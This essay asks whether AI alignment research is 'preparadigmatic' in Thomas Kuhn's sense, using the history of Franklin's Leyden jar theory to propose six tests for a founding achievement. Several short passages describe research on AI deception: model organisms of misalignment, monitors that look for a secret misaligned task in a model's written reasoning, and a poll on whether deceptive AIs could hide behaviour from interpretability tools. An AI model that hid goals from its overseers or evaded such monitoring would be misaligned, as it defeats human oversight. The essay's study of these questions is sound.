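# What kind of achievement could end alignment's preparadigmatic period

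## Fields without a shared foundation, and why alignment is called one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Alignment researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups often call the field "preparadigmatic". They mean, roughly, that they have no common starting point and disagree about what the problem is and what would count as progress on it.

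The idea goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), the second chapter of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn, a historian of science, was struck by how rarely physicists and chemists argue about the fundamentals of their subject, and wanted to know how they came to stop. Part of his answer is that they all learn from the same examples. Physics students work through much the same problems and begin research where the textbook leaves off. The textbook rests on some achievement that the whole profession accepts, as students of light in the eighteenth century accepted Newton's *Opticks*. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm. Here the word means a concrete piece of work that later researchers take as their model, though people now use it for almost any outlook or approach. Most scientists spend their careers on what Kuhn called normal science,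 which is research that takes the paradigm for granted and works on the problems it leaves open.

### Before the first paradigm

The preparadigmatic period is the stage before any of this exists. Kuhn's first example is the study of light. From antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, no single view of what light is won general acceptance. Some writers thought it was particles that bodies give off, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still others thought it involved something the eye sends out. These writers formed schools, meaning groups of researchers who share assumptions, favoured problems and methods that other groups in the same field do not accept. Each school drew on some larger philosophical system and treated as central the optical effects that its own theory explained best. It handled effects that fitted badly with ad hoc additions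 to the theory, or left them for later.

With no shared foundation, each writer on optics had to build the subject again from scratch. Writers could choose fairly freely which experiments to discuss, because the schools had not agreed on which effects a theory of light had to explain. They spent as much of their books disputing other schools as describing nature. Kuhn considered the members of these schools scientists, and Newton drew on their findings, but Kuhn thought their combined work amounted to something less than a science.

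The study of electricity was in much the same state in the early eighteenth century. Experimenters read one another's work, yet held almost as many theories as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction and charging by rubbing were the basic effects. They tended to explain repulsion as a mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, so they started from conduction but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. The disagreement lasted until the work of Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors gave most experimenters a shared theory.

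Without a paradigm, it is also hard to know which facts are worth collecting. Kuhn describes early fact-gathering as close to random. Seventeenth-century catalogues about heat, compiled in the manner of Francis Bacon, list heating by mixture, which later turned out to be very informative, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which no theory could explain for a long time. The compilers also left things out. Hardly any of the early catalogues of electrical effects mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. The bounce looked mechanical but was caused by electrical repulsion.

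### The schools of alignment

Alignment researchers disagree about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. Many engineers call a model aligned if it reliably does the task that people give it. A second group of researchers calls a system misaligned if its use creates or worsens an undesirable social trend. The third meaning comes from the people who first used the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016, and who worried that a future system might pursue its own goals and escape human control.

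These aims can conflict. Suppose a company trains its model to make up fewer facts. This is clear progress for the engineers and should please anyone who worries about misinformation. But as Jha and colleagues point out, someone who worries about an AI takeover may object, because the change makes a possibly misaligned system more competent without improving its goals.

The people who call alignment preparadigmatic are mostly thinking of the takeover problem, and they too are divided into schools. One school works on the mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. Its members define an idealised agent and try to prove what any such agent would do, such as whether it would let people switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, was for years the best-known organisation doing this work.

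Interpretability researchers start from real networks instead. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. The researchers try to find out what the network is computing by looking inside it.

A third school, scalable oversight, looks for ways for weaker supervisors, human or machine, to judge the work of more capable AI systems. In one scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model. Researchers then train a new model to reproduce the assisted person's answers, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat the process.

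The rest of the field, which is a large part, runs experiments on the behaviour and training of current models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one branch, the study of "model organisms", in which researchers try to produce misalignment in a real model under controlled conditions to see how easily it arises and which remedies work. The name alludes to the fruit flies that biologists study. In another branch, researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* describes tests in which researchers give one model a misaligned task, sometimes a secret one, and see whether a second model can detect it from the first model's written reasoning.

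Many people work in more than one of these schools, and the boundaries are looser than those between Kuhn's theorists of light. But as in Kuhn's example, each school picks its own central facts. Theorists mainly study an ideal agent that nobody has built, while interpretability researchers study mechanisms inside a network that anyone with the weights can inspect. Excellent work in one school may give the other no reason to change what it does.

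### Who applied Kuhn's word, and what they meant

An early and unusually specific use of the comparison concerned interpretability alone. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying "circuits", small groups of connected units in a network whose joint computation a person can work out from the strengths of the connections. Olah and colleagues wrote that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm felt "eerily reminiscent" of their own, and they credited the comparison to conversations with Tom McGrath of DeepMind. They wrote that interpretability had no consensus on its objects of study, its methods, or how to evaluate results.

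Interpretability researchers had the most trouble with evaluation. Those who came from deep learning wanted a benchmark, a standard test that would score each method. Those who came from the study of human-computer interaction preferred to try methods out on users. Olah and colleagues favoured the standard of natural science, in which a researcher makes a claim about a small part of a network, predicts what editing its connections will change, and then makes the edit to check. All three standards came from neighbouring fields, and a method that does well by one need not do well by the others. Researchers also hadn't settled whether the things they were looking for existed. Some thought it almost trivial that single units in a network respond to meaningful features such as curves or dogs' heads, while others thought most reported cases were mistakes.

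This is very close to Kuhn's picture, except that the essay uses "extraordinary science" for both kinds of field without a paradigm. Kuhn used the term for a mature field whose paradigm is breaking down. Such a field has old results that everyone once accepted and a good idea of which puzzles broke them, while a field that never had a paradigm has neither.

By 2021 people were calling alignment as a whole "preparadigmatic", mostly on the online forums where much alignment research first appears. Often this was a practical complaint that readers could not easily tell what a new post contributed without knowing who had written it and which camp the writer belonged to. The term's meaning has stayed loose. Some people use it just to mean that the field is young and confusing, and forum users have remarked that most people who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn.

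Alignment fits Kuhn's account awkwardly. He excluded from his pattern fields like biochemistry, which grew by dividing and recombining mature specialties. Alignment partly resembles these fields, because most of its experimenters trained in machine learning and share its tools, so they are not starting from nothing as early writers on optics did. Kuhn also noted that specialist journals and societies in the sciences usually appear when a group first accepts a paradigm, but that this does not hold for medicine, technology or law, which exist to meet an external need. Alignment also exists to meet an external need, so its conferences and funders are poor evidence that it has found a foundation.

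### What researchers agree on

If alignment is preparadigmatic, its researchers should disagree about what work is worth doing. Several surveys have asked them, and they disagree less than one might expect.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, from 2024, drew on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom AE Studio, a technology company, had recruited through two forums. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and tend to do. They were least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted one another's ranking quite accurately, so everybody knew which approaches were popular. In spite of this, they generally did not think that existing research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. In their written comments they complained of a lack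 of consensus on strategy and of objective measures of research impact. (AE Studio used a language model to summarise those comments, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings.)

A year later, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed survey. *Expert Survey* invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a wider field than alignment, and 53 replied. They scored areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The five areas on which raters agreed most all involved evaluating, monitoring or detecting something. Raters disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms, but they also disagreed about several areas of basic theory, particularly their tractability. Iterated distillation and amplification, which nine people rated, scored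 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability.

It makes some sense that researchers agree on evaluation, because a good test of whether a model can deceive people is useful whatever you believe causes deception. Agreeing on a remedy requires more shared theory, and the scores for remedies vary more.

The survey is a weak test of Kuhn's picture. Many areas had only a handful of raters, and the top-ranked one got its perfect score for importance from three people. More seriously, O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise. That is sensible if the aim is to guide funders, but it means the survey collected little evidence of what researchers think of work in other areas, which is how one would identify rival schools.

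*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Only 15% picked technical safety research as one of the sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, which put it tenth of 14 options. They may still have thought it important, since the question was about extra resources and many of them put policy and advocacy first. On whether to direct more effort at the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer was very slightly negative, at −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. The attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought it could prove solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour.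 Others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems.

Even these results probably understate the disagreement. One critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject, and another listed clusters of opinion outside that group, including academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of those clusters were decently represented.

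*What is the alignment community thinking* reports 2026 polls by CaML, a group that works on building compassion into AI systems. One poll asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, a question central to one school's programme. Among forum users who voted, 84% agreed. A panel of 14 researchers averaged +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with answers spread widely on both sides. The panel is a poor sample, since about half its members work mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering. Still, if the forum users are right, interpretability may fail in the very case for which many people want it. CaML also found that respondents read terms like "suffering" and "neglected" in different ways, which accounts for some of the disagreement in the other polls.

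Two studies of wider groups help show what experts disagree about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. They still disagreed more about misalignment than about many other risks, and the study links this to the lack of any historical record for estimating it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, found that the disciplines largely agreed on how severe the various risks are. They differed over how to study them, with sociotechnical researchers much more supportive than others of research with human participants.

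These survey results don't settle whether alignment has a paradigm, because they measure researchers' opinions, and a paradigm depends on how researchers work. Decades after Franklin, electricians still disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two. Kuhn counts them as sharing a paradigm because they decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions and carried on with the same work. Researchers can also agree in their opinions without sharing a practice. AE Studio's respondents ranked approaches similarly but had no common measure of progress. A more informative survey would ask researchers which results from outside their own school they rely on in their daily work, and what they would have to abandon if those results were false.

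In the cases Kuhn describes, one school usually produced a founding achievement, a concrete result that drew researchers away from rival schools and gave them further problems to solve. The schools did not negotiate a shared foundation. The question for alignment is what sort of result could provide one.

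## Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar

Kuhn's main example of a founding achievement is Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, a glass bottle that can hold a large electric charge. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn writes that this explanation was the most effective argument for Franklin's general theory of electricity. Historians have since corrected parts of this account, mostly those about how much of the theory was Franklin's.

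### The jar

Experimenters in the early eighteenth century produced electricity by rubbing glass, often with a machine in which a crank turned a glass globe against leather or cloth. They had no way of storing the charge, according to Distillations' *Leyden Jar Battery*. On 15 October 1745 Ewald von Kleist, a churchman in Pomerania, tried to store some in a liquid. According to Chemistry World's *Von Kleist's jar*, he filled a small medicine bottle with alcohol or water, put a nail through the cork and touched the nail to his machine. A glow around the nail lasted as he carried the bottle sixty paces round the room. When he then touched the nail with a finger, the shock stunned his arm and shoulder.

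The people Kleist wrote to could not at first reproduce his result, according to the University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars*. They may not have realized that the hand holding the bottle was part of the apparatus. Pieter van Musschenbroek, a physicist in Leyden, found the effect independently, and the jar is named after the city. Later makers replaced the hand with a metal coating around the outside, and the water with metal filings or foil. Every version has one conductor inside the glass and another outside, with a wire leading up from the inner one through the cork. To charge the jar, you hold it by the outside and touch the wire to the machine. You then discharge it by touching the wire with your other hand while still holding the outside, which gives you a painful shock.

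The jar charged strongly in the hand of a person standing on the floor, but it would not charge on glass or wax. Electricians expected the reverse, because a charged piece of metal keeps its charge only while it stands on something like glass or wax. If someone standing on the floor touches the metal, the charge escapes into the ground.

The jar was especially awkward for Jean-Antoine Nollet, the leading electrician in France. J. L. Heilbron's *Nollet, Jean-Antoine* describes his theory, in which electrical matter leaves an electrified body in jets while a matching current flows back from nearby objects and the air. The two currents nearly balance, so the body never runs out of electrical matter. Attraction and repulsion occur because these streams push whatever is in their way. It is hard to see how such a body could store anything, or why holding the jar while charging it should help. Yet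 *Sparks and Lightning* reports that Nollet's system had wider support until 1752 than any earlier electrical theory. For about seven years, then, most electricians accepted a theory that could not explain their most powerful instrument.

The glass was a further difficulty because most electricians thought that electrical matter passed through it easily. Their evidence was that a feather hanging inside a sealed bottle moves when someone brings a rubbed tube near the outside. In *Experiments and Observations on Electricity, Made at Philadelphia in America* (1751), Franklin pointed out that, if so, whatever went into the jar by the wire would run out through the glass into the experimenter's hand and down to the floor, and the jar would never charge, just as a metal bottle never does. He added that a jar with even the finest crack cannot hold a charge. Intact glass must therefore block something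 that a crack lets through.

### One fluid and a ledger

Franklin was a printer in Philadelphia. Peter Collinson, a fellow of the Royal Society in London, had sent the town's library company a glass tube with directions for electrical experiments, and Franklin wrote back to Collinson with his results. The 1751 book is mostly those letters.

Franklin started from the idea that rubbing moves a fluid, which he called electrical fire, from one body to another, rather than creating electricity. Every body normally holds a certain share of this fluid. A body with more than its share is "plus", or positive, and a body with less is "minus", or negative.

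Franklin supported this with an experiment on three people. A stands on wax and rubs a glass tube. B, also on wax, draws the charge off the tube with a knuckle. C stands on the floor and gets a spark from either of them, so both A and B seem electrified. But if A and B touch, the spark between them is stronger than the one C got, and afterwards neither has any charge left. In his terms, A has lost fluid to B, so the difference between A's deficit and B's surplus is larger than the difference between either of them and C's normal share. If A and B stay in contact during the rubbing, neither becomes electrified, because the fluid only circulates between them.

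In a letter to Collinson of 28 July 1747, Franklin counted the fluid in the jar the same way. He supposed that the top and bottom of the bottle each start with 20 units, and that each stroke of the rubbed tube adds one unit at the top, after which one unit leaves the bottom.

| Strokes | Wire and top | Bottom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
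| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

After *n* strokes the top holds 20 + *n* and the bottom 20 − *n*. Franklin made up the numbers for illustration and had no way to measure the real ones. The last column is the important one because it shows that a charged jar contains no more electricity than an uncharged one. Charging only changes where the fluid is.

This explains the jar's odd behaviour. Fluid can enter the top only if an equal amount can leave the bottom, so the outside needs a path to the ground, and a jar on wax has none. The shock is the fluid rushing from the surplus to the deficit through whoever is touching both. The fluid doesn't need to pass through the floor, and Franklin reported that a man standing on wax, with one hand round the jar and the other on the wire, felt the shock just as strongly.

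Franklin's account is wrong on one point. He thought a jar stopped charging because its outer coating had no electrical fluid left to give. A jar actually stops charging when it reaches the highest voltage the machine can produce, or when the charge leaks or sparks across. The outer coating is still far from empty at that point.

Franklin also could not understand why the fluid in the top did not cross to the bottom. He wrote that the two states were balanced in the bottle "in a manner that I can by no means comprehend".

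### The experiments

The 1747 letter lists eleven supporting experiments, most of which check the signs of the charges. In one, a small cork ball on a silk thread touches the wire of a charged jar and flies away, but the bottom of the jar then attracts it strongly. If a second wire is fixed to the outside and bent up to within a few inches of the first, a cork hung between them swings back and forth until the jar is discharged. Franklin thought the cork was carrying fluid from top to bottom. A jar cannot be charged while a wire connects its inside and outside, and Franklin used this to explain why jars fail when they are dirty or damp on the outside.

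In a second letter, dated April 1749, Franklin tested the idea that the total amount of fluid in a jar never changes. A man standing on wax discharged a jar through his body and was left with no charge. If the jar had lost fluid overall, the man would have kept it, since it could not escape through the wax. Franklin also hung jars in a chain, connecting the outside of each to the inside of the next and the last one to the floor. The fluid that left each jar charged the next. He also showed that a jar charges equally well backwards, when the experimenter holds it by the wire and puts the outside to the machine.

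The same letter describes how he and his colleagues located the charge. They had assumed it was crowded into the water. They charged a jar, stood it on glass and pulled out the cork and wire. The jar still gave a full shock, so the charge was not in the wire. They charged it again, took out the wire and poured the water into another bottle, which gave no shock. When they refilled the jar with fresh water from a teapot, it gave a shock.

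That left the glass. To test whether the bottle's shape mattered, they put a flat pane of window glass between two lead plates, charged it and took the plates away. Touching the bare glass produced only small pricking sparks. When they put the plates back and connected the two sides, they got a violent shock. Franklin concluded that the power was in "glass as glass", and that the metal only collected it from the whole surface at once. They then joined eleven such panes and called the result an electrical battery. *Selected Papers*, a collection from the American Institute of Physics, credits this letter with the first useful theory of a condenser (now usually called a capacitor), the general name for a device like the jar.

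One observation seemed to go against Franklin, because it looked very much as if fluid was going straight through the glass. A jar sits on a glass stand, with a metal bullet hanging from the machine a quarter of an inch above its wire and a knuckle at the same distance from its coating. Each time a spark jumps from the bullet to the wire, an equal spark jumps from the coating to the knuckle. The jar ends up charged, which it could not do if everything that went in came out again. Franklin argued that the fluid leaving must be different fluid, which had been in the outer part of the glass all along.

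By 1750 Franklin could answer the question that had stumped him in 1747. He proposed that the fluid cannot cross the glass but still repels fluid on the other side. Extra fluid on the inner surface therefore pushes fluid off the outer surface and into the hand holding the jar. The same repulsion explained the feather in the sealed bottle: charge outside the bottle drives fluid off the inner surface of the glass, and that fluid moves the feather.

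Franklin's claim about glass was too strong, because a Leyden jar works with any insulator. Heilbron, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Aepinus, Franz Ulrich Theodosicus* (2008), describes how Franz Aepinus, a German mathematician then in Berlin, built a working jar with air in place of the glass. The success of this air condenser helped persuade many electricians to drop Franklin's claim that glass was special while keeping the rest of his explanation.

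### What the theory could not explain

A worse problem was that Franklin's theory could not explain why two negative bodies repel each other. Franklin thought that a body with more fluid than it could absorb carried the extra around it as an "electrical atmosphere", and that two positive bodies repel because their atmospheres press on each other without mixing. Negative bodies have no atmosphere, so this explanation does not apply to them.

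Franklin himself found and published a problem with his explanation, which was that negatively charged bodies appear to repel each other. He hung a ball of damp cork against an iron ball on a glass stand and gave the iron a spark from the positive wire of a jar. The cork moved away. When he took that spark out again with the wire of an oppositely charged jar, the cork returned. When he took out a second spark, which left the iron negative, the cork moved away as before. He wrote in 1749 that nobody had satisfactorily accounted for this. Six years later, in *Electrical Experiments, Made in Pursuance of Those by Mr. Canton*, he still hedged, writing that negative bodies repel each other "or at least appear to do so". His colleague Ebenezer Kinnersley wondered whether they could do without the idea of repulsion. Franklin thought not, since repulsion occurs elsewhere in nature.

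I. Bernard Cohen, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Franklin, Benjamin* (2008), counts the atmospheres among the weakest parts of the theory. He considers its great strength to be its account of induction, the charging of one body by another that does not touch it. Suppose an experimenter holds a positive body near a piece of metal on an insulating stand, briefly touches the metal with a finger, and removes first the finger and then the positive body. The metal is now negative. Franklin's followers could easily predict this, because in their theory the positive body repels fluid from the metal into the finger, and the fluid cannot return once the finger is gone. Cohen quotes J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, who still used the fluid picture in the laboratory because it gave the answer in seconds.

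### Aepinus, Symmer and Coulomb

Aepinus solved the repulsion problem in 1759, in a Latin treatise known as the *Tentamen*. He dropped the atmospheres and assumed only forces acting at a distance. As in Franklin's theory, particles of fluid repel each other and attract particles of ordinary matter. Aepinus added that particles of matter repel each other too.

In modern notation the reasoning is short. Take two bodies, each with 1 unit of matter and its normal 1 unit of fluid, and count repulsion as positive. The fluid in one repels the fluid in the other with a force of 1. The fluid in each attracts the matter in the other, which contributes −2. The sum is −1, so two ordinary uncharged objects would pull each other together electrically, which they do not do. A repulsion of 1 between matter and matter brings the total to zero. Now let the bodies hold 1 + *a* and 1 + *b* units of fluid, where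 a negative number means a deficit. The total force is

(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − (1 + *a*) − (1 + *b*) + 1 = *ab*

The product *ab* is positive when *a* and *b* are both surpluses or both deficits. Two negative bodies therefore repel, which closes the gap in Franklin's theory. Aepinus also made surprising predictions, such as that the repulsion between two positive bodies should turn into attraction at close range if one has a much stronger charge than the other.

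The idea that matter repels matter looked strange beside Newton's gravity. In the same year, Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids. In a two-fluid theory, each fluid repels itself and attracts the other, so the second fluid replaces matter in Aepinus's theory and the equation above does not change. William Whewell confirms in *History of Electricity* that the one-fluid theory can be made to give the same results as the two-fluid theory, which is why the dispute did so little harm.

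Franklin's explanation dealt only with amounts of fluid. Later electricians learned to measure electricity, and they distinguished the amount of charge from its tension, roughly what is now called voltage. They defined a body's capacity as the charge it holds for a given tension. This explained two facts that Franklin had recorded but could not connect. He had found that a bottle with too thick a bottom will not charge, and that a thin glass bubble an inch across can give as great a shock as a man can well bear. Both fit the rule that capacity rises with the area of the glass and falls with its thickness.

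Charles-Augustin Coulomb then measured the force between two small charged bodies and found that it falls with the square of the distance between them, as gravity does. Earlier attempts with ordinary pan balances had found no simple rule. According to Kuhn, Coulomb succeeded because he already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and so built an apparatus to measure the force between bodies small enough to treat as points. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* adds that the result surprised no one and that several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted it.

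### How well Kuhn's account holds up

Kuhn called it an "unfortunate simplification" to attach a single name, such as Franklin's, to such a long episode, and he dated the change only to "sometime between 1740 and 1780". He thought that by the end of that period electricians could take the foundations of their subject for granted, but he warned that such transitions are seldom as sudden as his outline made them look.

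Some of the theory was not Franklin's even at the start. He worked with three other experimenters in Philadelphia, and one of them, Thomas Hopkinson, discovered that a needle fixed to a metal rod lets the charge leak away. In London, William Watson reached the idea of surplus and deficit at about the same time, as Whewell notes, though Cohen argued that the two theories differed in other respects. They seem to have differed over the jar, since Franklin complained in 1749 that Watson's latest book still put the charge in the metal touching the glass.

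R. W. Home's *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* (1972) attributes the theory of electrical action at a distance to Aepinus, whereas Franklin had explained repulsion by the contact of atmospheres. If Home is right, the belief that Kuhn says guided Coulomb's apparatus was missing from Franklin's explanation of the jar. Aepinus can't simply replace Franklin in Kuhn's account, because his *Tentamen* was hard to find and harder to read, and Heilbron concludes that Volta, Cavendish and Coulomb largely worked out their own views before they came across it.

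*Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians no longer see Franklin's ideas as a revolution in electrical theory, but as one stage in a long evolution. The word "revolution" is a little unfair to Kuhn, who used it for the replacement of one paradigm by another and presented Franklin's paradigm as electricity's first. The point about evolution is harder to answer, because it casts doubt on whether any single result established the paradigm. Franklin's contemporaries may have sensed this. Heilbron notes in *Franklin's physics* (1976) that they called Franklin the Kepler of electricity and Volta its Newton.

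Franklin's followers also agreed less than Kuhn implies. Home shows that many of them changed the theory as they adopted it. Kinnersley told Franklin it was an established law that electric fluid at different densities attracts, so as to even out. Franklin replied that this law was either not well founded or not well expressed. Giambatista Beccaria, an Italian supporter whose book Franklin admired, came to explain attraction by air pressure. In his account, the flowing fluid drove out the air between two bodies, and the air behind them pushed them together. When Kinnersley joked about "electrical orthodoxy", Franklin answered that it was orthodoxy "with some at present, but not with all".

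Even so, Home agrees that the theory was quickly and widely accepted, and that with it electricians first began to treat electrification as the accumulation of a charge from elsewhere. Nollet and others had treated it as the stirring up of matter already in the body. The idea of accumulated charge was narrower than a complete theory of electricity, but electricians could work with it. Franklin, Kinnersley and Beccaria could disagree about why charged bodies attract and still agree on which parts of any arrangement of jars, wires and people standing on wax would end up positive and which negative.

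## What makes a result a founding achievement

Franklin's followers disagreed about a good deal but still worked from the same example. In *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn gives two characteristics a founding achievement must have to make this possible. It must be unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing ways of doing science, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve.

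"Adherents" here means researchers who build their own work on the result. People who only praise or cite it do not count, though there are usually many more of them.

### A solved problem that others can extend

Kuhn insisted that scientists share a particular piece of work, and that the principles people later extract from it cannot replace it. He gave his reasons in *Reflections on My Critics*, an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

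One example is Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, which relates the force on a body to its mass and acceleration. In that form the law is only a sketch, and physicists have to rewrite it for each problem. For a falling stone it becomes

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen and *t* the time. For a pendulum of length *l*, at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

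*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*²

Kuhn claimed that physicists have few rules for getting from the general law to these versions. Students work through solved problems until a new situation looks like one they have met before, and then they can write down the right equation. Until then, the law is little more to them than a string of symbols. By 1970 Kuhn wanted to call these solved problems "exemplars", because "paradigm" had picked up so many meanings, several of them his own, that he felt he had lost control of the word.

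Later scientists develop the model further. Kuhn compares it to a common-law court decision, which later judges apply to cases the first court never considered. Newton's theory of gravity implied that the force between two unit masses at unit distance is the same everywhere in the universe. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its size, and about a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could measure it. Physicists have been improving the figure ever since. It was a good problem for them because they knew from the theory that there was a single number to find.

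In Kuhn's account, a paradigm gains its status only by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that the group has come to recognise as acute. It need not solve any of them completely, and Kuhn says no paradigm ever explains all the facts that people can set against it. At first it is mostly a promise that the same approach will work elsewhere. Franklin's theory, which did not explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other, was normal in being incomplete.

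### From proto-science to science

Kuhn sets a stricter standard in his 1970 essay, where he discusses "proto-sciences", fields that produce testable conclusions but develop more like philosophy or the arts, with constant criticism and repeated fresh starts. His examples are chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century, heredity before the mid-nineteenth, and many of the social sciences of his own day. He writes that such a field matures when it acquires a theory and techniques that meet four conditions.

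The field must make concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena, and those predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. The prediction techniques must be based on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to make them more precise and apply them more widely. Improving the techniques must be hard enough to occupy very talented people.

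Kuhn's comparison of astronomy with astrology shows the condition about consistent success most clearly. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy could always predict a planet's position within a known margin of error. Some of the astrologers' predictions also came true, but except for those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle, astrologers could not say in advance which predictions would come true.

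In an earlier essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn concluded that astrology was a craft, with rules to apply but no puzzles to solve. Astrologers explained their failures by saying that the astronomical tables were inaccurate and that few clients knew the exact moment of their birth. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these excuses, since doctors and weather forecasters offer similar ones, but it troubled him that a failed forecast gave the astrologer nothing to do next. An astronomer whose prediction failed could check old observations, make new ones or adjust the geometry. The astrologer faced so many possible sources of error, most of them beyond anyone's control, that no particular failure pointed to a particular repair. Kuhn thought medicine had been much the same kind of craft until the nineteenth century.

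The comparison reflects poorly on some practical work on alignment. Suppose a training method makes a model honest in most conversations, but nobody can predict where it will fail. The method may be well worth using, as much old medicine was, but when it fails, the engineers learn little about what to change.

Kuhn's conditions also fit some schools better than others. One speaker in the dialogue *Empirical vs Mathematical Joints of Nature* describes agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, as a field in which people agree on whether a framework has resolved their confusion, rather than one that predicts phenomena. The speaker says it hasn't yet reduced anyone's confusion, and concedes that people can feel less confused while believing things that make no sense. Under Kuhn's conditions, a framework that resolved confusion without predicting anything could not by itself turn a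 proto-science into a science. It might still found a branch of mathematics, since theorems aren't expected to make predictions and Kuhn thought mathematics had possessed firm paradigms since prehistory. But it would be hard to persuade people who study real networks to work from it.

In 1962 Kuhn mostly described what an achievement does to a group of researchers, and in 1970 what a theory enables them to do. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar fits the 1962 description better. It let electricians reliably predict the signs of charges, but not yet their amounts.

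In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn revised his account to say that the schools of a field's early period each have their own paradigm too. When the field matures, it gets a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures researchers that a clever enough person will succeed. So shared models and methods among interpretability researchers, for example, wouldn't show that alignment has matured, because Kuhn would have expected any school to have them.

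### Six tests

Together these texts suggest six questions to ask of any candidate.

1. Is it a specific piece of solved work that other researchers can take as a model, rather than an outlook or a programme?
2. Does it solve an acute problem, meaning one that members of several schools, and not only the school that solves it, already regard as pressing?
3. Does it solve that problem better than the rival schools do?
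4. Does it let researchers predict some class of cases reliably, with a theory that explains why the predictions work there and where they stop working?
5. Does it leave hard problems that a skilled researcher can expect to solve, and a way to tell when someone has solved one?
6. Have researchers from rival schools begun to build their own work on it, and have they kept doing so?

Nobody can answer the last question until some years after the result appears. The others can be judged sooner, though the one about prediction deserves some leniency, since Kuhn allowed that a paradigm could start as a promise of success. Even an impressive result fails outright if it leaves no problems for other researchers to work on.

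A theory can meet the criteria on the list without being true. Franklin was wrong about glass, but electrical researchers still used his explanation in a great deal of their work.

### Results that are easy to mistake for one

Around 1729 Stephen Gray discovered that electricity travels along some materials and not others. The discovery was remarkable, but it didn't unite electricians. Some built their theories on it and others put it aside. Until someone can explain an effect, each school can decide for itself how much the effect matters. The Leyden jar was much harder to ignore, but even it changed how electricians worked only once it had been explained.

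Useful techniques often spread without the ideas behind them. After Copernicus published his system in 1543, most astronomers accepted its mathematics but rejected or ignored its claim that the earth orbits the sun, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*. They still wanted to calculate where the planets would appear, and his methods helped.

John Dalton's atomic theory is a harder case. In the postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn writes that chemists in the early nineteenth century all came to use Dalton's rules, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions by weight, while still arguing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. The case resembles that of Copernicus, except that Dalton's rules changed what chemists were studying. Chemists had classed alloys as compounds before Dalton, and afterwards they classed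 them as mixtures. When one school borrows a technique from another, it is worth checking whether the borrowers have taken on new problems or are just solving their old ones faster.

A result can set a record for precision without being a founding achievement. Tycho Brahe measured the positions of stars and planets more precisely than anyone before him, and Kuhn lists him among the scientists whose fame rests on precision rather than on discovering anything new. Astronomers already agreed that precise positions were worth having, so Brahe's success did not require any of them to change their minds. Brahe himself kept the earth at the centre of the universe. Johannes Kepler later used the measurements to work out how the planets actually move, and other people learned how to proceed from his solution rather than from the measurements.

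A record on an AI benchmark is usually a higher score on a test that people already valued. Occasionally it comes with a method that most of the field then adopts. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had stopped designing visual features by hand and were training networks instead. They would have had no reason to switch if the same score had come from a method that nobody could reuse.

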